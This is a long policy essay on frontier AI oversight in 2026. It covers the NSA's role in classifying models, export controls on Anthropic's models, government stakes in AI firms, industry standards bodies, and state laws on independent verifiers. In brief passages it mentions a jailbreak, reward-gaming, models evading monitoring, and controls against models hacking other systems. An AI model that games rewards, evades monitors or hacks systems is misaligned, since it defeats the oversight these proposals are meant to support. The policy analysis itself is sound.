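President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It called for a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose abilities in cyberattack and defense exceed a set threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision using classified tests. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

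The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a May draft allowed 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The NSA is well qualified to judge, but it has its own interests. It protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that is good at finding software flaws would help with both. An agency that wants to use such a model might set the threshold in a way that favors its own access.

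Ten days after the order disclaimed mandatory licensing, the government used export controls to much the same effect. On June 12 it told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic but also builds competing models, had warned the government about it.

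Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also pointed out that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The company had a great deal of money at stake, but the government published no evidence against its account.

Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let selected organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted all controls. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had pressed the department to help Anthropic restore access.

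A department responsible for promoting business had acted more harshly than the company thought justified, so a duty to promote industry does not always lead to leniency. The reversal is harder to interpret. The government may have lifted the controls because Anthropic had reduced the risk, or because senior officials wanted an American product back on sale. In his announcement, Lutnick cited both two weeks of analysis and strengthening "America's leadership in AI". Because CAISSI's reports had been halted, outsiders had no official assessment to compare with the decision.

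The White House also asked OpenAI to release its upcoming GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

### Shares in AI companies and their suppliers

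Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals by late October 2026 in which the administration had taken shares or warrants, which are rights that can later be exchanged for shares. In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for its largest holding, a stake in the chipmaker Intel. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) notes that $5.7 billion of this was grant money the government had already awarded but not yet paid, so the government turned a subsidy into an ownership stake.

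Intel's share price then rose sharply. The government's stake was worth as much as $61 billion before it fell to about $41 billion within weeks. The $20 billion paper loss is 2,000 times CAISI's regular annual budget.

| Stake | Size | Who holds or would hold it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9 percent | US government, through the Commerce Department | Agreed in August 2025 |
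| Nvidia | Not specified | Not specified | Trump has said he is open to it; no plan announced |
| OpenAI and other leading developers | 5 percent of each | A public fund | Early talks reported in July; no deal announced |
| Large AI companies, under Senator Sanders's bill | 50 percent of each | A fund run by an independent commission | In committee since June |

The government has a financial interest in Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, even though it owns no shares in the company. Under a January 2026 rule, it receives part of the proceeds when it permits certain sales of AI chips to China, as Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) explains. The government requires these permits because advanced chips could strengthen China's military, but it now earns money each time it grants one.

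The talks with OpenAI went further because they concerned a developer. Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* valued the stake at $42.6 billion. Altman argued that the public should share in the gains from AI, and OpenAI suggested that other leading developers also contribute. The report appeared within days of the news that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A developer should not be negotiating a gift of that size with the people deciding whether it may sell its product, even though there is no evidence that OpenAI offered shares in exchange for a release.

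A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in shares, that would give the public half of each company. According to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), the bill would cover firms with more than $200 million in receipts from AI services, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. These firms would also have to separate their AI business from their other business. This would not necessarily separate builders from financiers, because building models and renting out computing power for AI would both count as AI business.

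*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a seven-member commission. The president would choose its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use its votes to block company decisions that it thought harmful. The bill had a single sponsor and had not left the Senate Finance Committee by August. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders has kept campaigning, and The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports that he called in December for Congress to act immediately.

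### The case for and against public ownership

Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the profits. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, likewise think critics of government shareholdings overlook their civic benefits. A tax could also distribute the profits, but voting shares provide control as well. Sanders told the AP that the public needs "a significant seat at the table" to prevent terrible things.

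The better safety argument for public ownership is that it gives a government some control over the company. A regulator can generally stop only what the law lets it stop, and AI develops faster than legislatures write laws. A government with half the shareholder votes could oppose a dangerous project that no law forbids, and could help replace a chief executive who insisted on it. It also has reason to care about harm to people who are not customers, because it would have to deal with all the damage from an accident, including damage that a private company could never pay for.

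The main argument against government ownership is that the regulator would profit from each release. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that distributing 5 percent of it each year could pay every American more than $1,000 annually. If strict safety rules permanently cut the value of the shares by a fifth, the payment would eventually fall by about $200. Strict rules would then cost voters as well as officials money. The rules might be well worth that loss, but people would notice the smaller payment every year and would not see the disaster that the rules had prevented.

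Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that Sanders's plan would give the government reasons to make sure the companies never fail. A government might, for example, rescue a careless developer or keep a safer newcomer out of the market. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, says the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but may favor companies in which it owns a stake over their competitors. Taking the same percentage of every developer would reduce this favoritism but not the temptation to be lenient toward all of them.

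### Three ways to protect the regulator

No government has tried these remedies on a large stake in a frontier developer, so the evidence has to come from other industries.

Non-voting shares are the simplest option. The Intel deal comes close to this, since the government has no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. This protects Intel from political interference, but the government still wants a higher share price. For AI safety, this is close to the worst combination, because the public keeps the financial interest that was the best reason against owning shares, without the control that was the best reason for owning them.

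Another remedy is to have one agency hold the government's shares and another regulate the company. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, recommends this for state-owned companies in general. Norway, for example, owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and its trade ministry manages the shares. A different ministry handles oil policy, and offshore safety has had its own regulator since 2004. The regulator's inspectors can close a platform without having to explain the lost revenue to the trade ministry.

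The United States lacks this separation because the Commerce Department contains CAISSI and also made the Intel investment. Moving the shares to the Treasury would help somewhat, but the president can dismiss both secretaries, and in June the treasury secretary was among those pressing for Anthropic's models to return. CBS News reports that Democrats are concerned about the lack of safeguards to keep government shareholdings from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions. Democrats will control Congress from January and are expected to investigate.

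A fund at arm's length from the government can do more to separate ownership from regulation, depending on what it owns. OpenAI's proposal was reportedly modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of Alaska's oil revenue in a wide range of assets, so a bad year for one oil company hardly affects it. A fund that kept its shares in a few AI companies would be much more exposed. The commission in Sanders's bill would have this exposure, and the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank critical of the bill, notes that the bill's fund would be part of the Treasury.

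A fund could instead sell its AI shares over several years and buy a broad mix of investments. This would remove most of the conflict of interest, but the public would lose its shareholder votes and gain less if AI companies flourished. A government that wants control through ownership has to accept some conflict of interest. If it mainly wants to share the profits with the public, an ordinary tax carries less risk.

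### China

The Chinese state invests in AI companies, regulates them and buys from them. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, studied these roles through company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, with cases including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. They found that the state usually holds a minority stake and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares with special rights, while private managers, often the founders, run the company day to day.

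As a regulator, the central government sets goals, and local governments pursue them mainly through subsidies, tax breaks and selective oversight. This makes regulation hard to separate from subsidy. A city official who pays a company to follow national priorities also wants it to grow, hire people and stay in the city, and strict oversight puts those aims at risk. Companies also help shape the rules. As a buyer, the state limits what companies may do with government data, and many companies rely on other data instead.

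The overlap extends to China's ministries. The Ministry of Science and Technology chose the private companies that China calls its AI national champions. In 2023, it and the state's main economic planning body were among the seven agencies that jointly issued the country's rules for generative AI. From the start, those rules had to accommodate industrial policy as well as safety and security concerns.

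Cheng and Lim use this evidence to argue that the state's approach is more collaborative than outsiders assume. They acknowledge that public documents cannot reveal every channel of influence, and they did not set out to measure results. Their findings also suggest that a small stake is a poor guide to a government's power over a company. The Communist Party's leadership has authority over investors, regulators and buyers, so dividing these roles among agencies would not create an independent regulator.

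### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission enforces the AI Act through its AI Office and also spends heavily to build up a European AI industry. When the Office opened in 2024, it had separate units for regulation and compliance, the safety of the most capable models, AI research, innovation policy, and socially useful applications. Different officials therefore assess models and award research grants, but they belong to the same directorate.

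In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, very large computing centers for training advanced models. It later proposed giving management of the scheme to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a separate body through which the EU and its member states develop supercomputers. This keeps construction at some distance from enforcement, but the Commission still has a role in both. The AI Act gives it the power to fine model providers, and one commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for AI regulation and for Europe's technological sovereignty.

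If the French developer Mistral AI trained a model in a gigafactory and the AI Office then found a serious risk in it, withdrawing the model would embarrass the Commission as an investor. If the Commission were lenient instead, American companies facing the same rules could reasonably ask whether it was protecting a European rival, even if its engineers had judged every model the same way.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI investment. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British AI infrastructure and closer sharing of technical information with the institute. The department has also promised up to £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies. A minister seeking investment from a developer might prefer that an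 awkward report be delayed or withheld. Lenient enforcement is not a risk, because the institute does not regulate.

So far the British institute has done better than CAISI, which is in a similar position. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the institute had found and none that CAISI had found. The companies wrote those reports, and CAISI may have found flaws that it could not disclose. Still, the institute has more money and staff, and better links inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Britain's experience suggests that an assessor can do good work inside a department that promotes AI, at least while ministers value its findings.

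### Public and international laboratories

Some proposals would have governments build frontier AI themselves. The least ambitious would add a public developer to the private ones. In 2025 Swiss public universities released an open language model called Apertus, though it was well behind the frontier. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence before China. A government with its own developer would be competing with the companies it was supposed to regulate.

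The most ambitious arrangements would deliberately combine the production and stewardship of frontier AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. It would put safety first, work under tight security and share the benefits among its members. Private companies could continue to build narrower systems.

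The idea resembles the American plan of 1946 for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run its most dangerous nuclear plants. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which set out the reasoning, doubted that inspectors alone could control nuclear weapons, because inspectors need to know as much as the people they inspect and talented scientists would not spend their careers policing others. An authority that did its own research would attract them. Cheating would also be easier to recognize, because anyone else found mining uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever reason they gave. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the United Nations never adopted it.

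The best argument for a single AI laboratory is that it would have no competitors. Much of the pressure on a developer's safety team comes from the fear that a rival will release first. Moving the team to another organization protects it from that pressure, but the developer still has reason to hurry. A sole developer with no sales to protect would lose little by spending another six months on an ambiguous test.

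That argument depends on the ban. If one large country stayed outside, or if better methods let a small group train a dangerous model on ordinary computers, the laboratory would be racing again. Its staff would still want their projects to succeed, as the Atomic Energy Commission's staff did, and no other organization would have comparable experience to check their work. The laboratory would therefore need outside assessors even more than a private company does, and would have to train many of them itself.

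## Developers that write the rules

A single public laboratory would deliberately combine production with stewardship. Private developers also combine the two when they set safety rules for their own industry, a practice called self-regulation.

Being consulted about rules is different from setting them. Leading developers helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the European Commission decides whether the code is good enough and enforces the law behind it. Developers who can block a proposed rule they dislike are regulating themselves, not just being consulted. The distinction can be less clear in practice, because a government that gets all its technical advice from companies may never think of a rule they would dislike.

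A company's own safety framework is self-regulation by one firm. In the second half of 2026, developers began planning rules for the whole industry.

### The Hassabis proposal

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed an American standards body for the most capable models. The federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. The body would write the tests and update them, perhaps every quarter. It would also decide which models count as frontier models and exempt the rest. Most of its funding would probably come from industry, because skilled staff and large-scale testing are expensive.

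At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Developers would have the most influence at the beginning. Hassabis wants the body to consult them when it develops its first tests, and only later to build held-out tests, which developers have not seen and so cannot train their models to pass.

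Rivals such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred something stronger, a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

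### FINRA, the model for the plan

Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. It also licenses their staff, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, an essay critical of Hassabis's plan, puts FINRA's operating revenue for 2024 at $1.62 billion. Member firms paid $958.8 million of this to fund regulation, and fines brought in another $66 million.

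The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, can overturn its disciplinary decisions and can bring its own cases against the same firms. The industry funds FINRA, but nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

Even with these powers, FINRA may be lenient. Tech Trenches cites Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. FINRA's rules cover investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and share sales. Tuch found FINRA had sanctioned only 18 of them, and none for advising on a merger of public companies or a registered sale of securities. He called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure.

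The count does not measure how many bankers broke the rules, and the SEC or private lawsuits may have dealt with some who did. It is also weak evidence of how FINRA treats brokers who cheat ordinary customers, a larger part of its work. Still, it is hard to believe that six years of active policing, starting in the year of a financial crisis, would have found no such case.

FINRA also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can offend almost any one of them with little risk to its budget. If five AI developers funded a standards body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. The body would have good reason to keep all five happy, unless the law required them to pay.

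### A standards body without the government

On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027.

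The companies had first wanted federal oversight. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). A Chinese account of The Information's report, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

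SAFA would set standards for outside testing before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The planners had not decided who could join or whether SAFA would test models itself, which might duplicate the work of the Commerce Department's testing center, then still called CAISI. They did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was a possible scientific adviser, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. Her appointment would link METR, which refuses developers' money, to a body that developers created.

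SAFA's planners also modeled it on FINRA, but SAFA would have no equivalent of the SEC, which supervises FINRA. Unless a law requires membership, developers can decline to join, and a member that dislikes a ruling can resign. By early December, the companies had not announced a launch, who would pay for SAFA, or what it could do to a developer that broke its rules.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

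On September 29 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes its four commitments. Each company promised to have:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
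2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all these people and makes sure problems are fixed.

The wording of the third commitment lets each company decide what its controls are intended to do. If a company intends to review 1 percent of its AI agents' actions for signs of hacking, and its staff do so, the auditor can truthfully report that the control is operating as intended, even though nobody reviews the other 99 percent. The companies would also write the common standards, since they agreed to meet regularly to develop them.

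Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for it. The Cato Institute approves of this freedom because it avoids the problems of government licensing. But it also leaves companies with the same powers that made audits unreliable in other industries where the audited company paid.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might act against a company that broke its public promise. It also worries that the government could punish companies in ways the agreement doesn't mention, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. A careful company that had annoyed the White House could therefore face a severe penalty even if a careless one faced none.

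It is too early to say whether the agreement has changed much. OpenAI signed up four outside evaluators in November, but Altman had promised embedded evaluators before the White House meeting.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who pays | Who can punish | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA, mostly with SEC approval | Member firms | FINRA and the SEC | Operating |
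| Hassabis's proposal | A new body, at first in consultation with developers | Mostly industry | Nobody at first; later, models that failed could not be deployed in the US | Draft order for a public-private body stalled |
| SAFA | A body set up by three developers | Not announced | Not announced | No launch announced |
| Joint Commitment | Each company, then all of them together | Presumably each company | No agreed mechanism; perhaps the FTC | Signed; voluntary |

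### Choosing the yardstick

Developers need a common measure to apply a common standard, and OpenAI proposed one in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He named no initial limit, as do Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they favored basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and described perplexity as OpenAI's closest approximation of "model IQ".

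Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss, and lower is better for both. OpenAI would measure them after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

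Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he objected that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of four OpenAI models, using a capability score on which higher is better:

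| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. A limit on pretraining alone might lead them to do more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. He would combine several measures, including testing finished models, testing whether models can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also have companies wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

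Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems himself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that he admitted perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It adds that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

This went well as a scientific discussion. Within two weeks, two rivals had published commercially sensitive data, and one had shown a serious flaw in the other's proposal. Rivals have good reason to expose a measure that favors one of them. For example, a limit on loss would mostly restrain companies that rely on pretraining, so a company that relies on it more than its competitors do would quickly object.

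But rivals have less reason to expose a measure that suits them all. Every developer would like a limit set just beyond its next model, and none would lose sales by keeping quiet about it. Someone also has to decide when a company has made enough safety progress to cross a limit. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. A public steward could use the same data and hear the same arguments, then choose the measure and the limit itself.

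### The case for industry rules

Developers know things that legislators do not. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's law on frontier AI uses that number as its threshold, so it may miss some very capable models, and only the company had the figures to show this. This is a good reason to require developers to disclose such figures and to ask for their advice, but a weaker reason to give them the final decision.

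Industry rules can also change faster than laws. A standards body could replace outdated tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, while a legislature might take years. But the industry has not been especially quick so far. In July, Hassabis told Axios he wanted a body operating by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026), but SAFA may not open until 2027.

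In the United States, the best argument for industry rules is that there may be no federal law for some time, and a voluntary standard is better than none. Trump opposes a federal law, and Duball quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the House's earlier AI principles and legislative solutions. The argument is less persuasive elsewhere. The EU already enforces a law, and in November the Australian government said it would pass mandatory rules and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government gave no start date or draft bill.

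### The case against

Companies that write their own rules may write lenient ones. Tech Trenches argues that developers who help design a test influence the result even if everyone is honest. It calls for public funding for the standards body and independent tests from the first day. If a new body needs the developers' help to write good tests, it could ask them for draft questions and keep the final ones secret.

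Industry rules may also delay laws by making them seem unnecessary. Zuckerberg and Huang reportedly helped stop a government-backed standards body, then signed an agreement with no enforcement mechanism. This fits the suspicion that companies use voluntary promises to avoid binding rules, though both men may sincerely believe that companies manage safety better.

Amodei's behavior suggests the opposite. He also signed the agreement, but on November 30 he called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei presents these requirements as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The agreement says that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law. Voluntary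 rules could even help legislators see which requirements work. Whether they delay a law probably depends mostly on what the companies lobby for.

Rules written by the leading companies can also keep out new ones. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reports that the AI company Cohere raised the charge of a cartel.

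A lenient rule can still keep rivals out. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion, but 10 percent for one that brings in $50 million. The large company may hardly have to change what it does, but the small one may give up.

Hassabis's answer is to exempt models below the frontier. Tech Trenches replies that a fixed threshold would soon catch small companies, because Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that pretraining becomes about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, after three years a developer could reach the same ability with a twenty-seventh of the computing power. Hassabis wants the body to keep updating the threshold, but the large companies paying for it might prefer a fixed one. However, a dangerous model is no safer because a small company built it, so a fairer solution would be to test every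 model that has the same dangerous abilities and charge small developers less.

Antitrust law is another reason for someone other than the developers to set capability limits. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking that law, even if their purpose is safety. If a regulator with legal authority imposed the same limit on all of them, they would not need such an agreement, and a small developer that thought the limit unfair could challenge it in court.

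## Institutional designs that separate the roles

A government that wants someone other than the developers to write and apply the rules must decide who sets the standard, who chooses the assessor, who pays, who does the assessing and who enforces the result. Most designs now in law or under debate take one or two of these roles from developers and leave them the rest.

### Licensed private verifiers

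In 2019 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would write the detailed rules and compete for customers, and the government would revoke the license of any that fell short. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that supporters of such plans think officials understand AI less well than the laboratories do and that fixed rules cannot keep up with it. Supporters also argue that private bodies are closer to the technology and that competition should push them to improve.

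This works only if the government can tell which regulators are falling short. It can count cases of frequent harms such as fraud. But suppose a lax regulator lets the yearly chance that one of its customers causes a catastrophe rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The regulator would still have a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years, and its lenient rules would attract customers in the meantime.

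*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by a private body that the government has authorized. The body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from tort suits (private claims for damages) over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Ball wants several bodies to compete so that different approaches are tried. The bodies would oversee whole companies rather than single models, because developers change their models almost weekly. They could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

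An opt-in scheme limits how strict the private body can be. Suppose a developer expects to lose $30 million a year to suits over misuse, and joins because certification costs only $10 million. If the body then demands a safeguard that costs another $25 million a year, the developer does better to leave and face the suits, or to find a body that doesn't require it. Ball's proposal includes protections against a race to the bottom among the bodies, but even a body with no competitors could not demand more than the legal protection was worth.

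Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned his idea into model legislation. The private bodies in most American proposals are now the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that Scholl criticized.

A private regulator can penalize companies, as FINRA does when it fines or expels a brokerage firm, while a verifier can only grant, refuse or withdraw a certificate. The effect of a refusal depends on the surrounding law. If a company may not release a model without a certificate, a refusal amounts to a ban. If the certificate brings legal protection worth $30 million a year, a refusal costs the company that much. If it brings only good publicity, the company can release the model anyway. A private body that could issue fines would be harder to ignore, but it would be judging and punishing the companies whose fees fund it, and they would need somewhere to appeal.

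### State laws on outside assessors

Several American states passed laws on outside assessors in 2026, but only Illinois made developers hire one.

California's SB 813 originally resembled Ball's plan. In the first version, which BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025) summarizes, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies for three-year terms to write safety standards and certify AI models. Developers that met the standards would have earned a shield from tort liability. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 has no such shield. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

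The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A state agency then has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO. The agency must consider whether an applicant is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. Developers are not required to hire an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive, and auditors must register by 2029.

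Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on July 6, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 1, 2028, each of these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law.

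The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a company from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, but may restrict note-taking or require that documents be read on the company's premises. The company still chooses the auditor, agrees on the fee and decides whether to hire it again, as the factories in Gujarat did. The act also does not define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether a joint business such as Anthropic's with Accenture counts as one.

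The auditor checks compliance and need not test any model. The company decides in its own framework how dangerous a model has to be before precautions apply, so an auditor could truthfully give a clean report to a company whose framework requires very little. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

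The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot program that is closer to a regulatory market and runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes which harms it will check for, how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The assessor therefore drafts the standard, and the state decides whether to accept it.

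Developers take part voluntarily. A verified company sued for injury or property damage can use its verification as evidence if its IVO checks for that kind of harm. It cannot use the verification against the state, and a company that acted recklessly or misled its IVO cannot use it at all. Organizations applying to become IVOs must describe how they will avoid conflicts of interest, but the act has no rule on who pays them. The department can withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the harm that the IVO claimed to prevent and the IVO's methods were seriously flawed. An IVO therefore risks losing its approval over a false pass, but only after the harm has occurred.

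Connecticut must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then the state can tell whether companies have signed up, but 15 months is much too short to show whether verified models cause fewer serious accidents.

### Federal proposals and the Commerce Department

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by December 4, 2026, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

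Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave the most to developers, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, had two outside checks for very large developers. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* defines these as developers with more than $5 billion in revenue. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, an IVO would judge whether a company's framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, and an auditor would certify that the company was following it. The IVO's review would fill a gap in the Illinois law, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to judge the framework.

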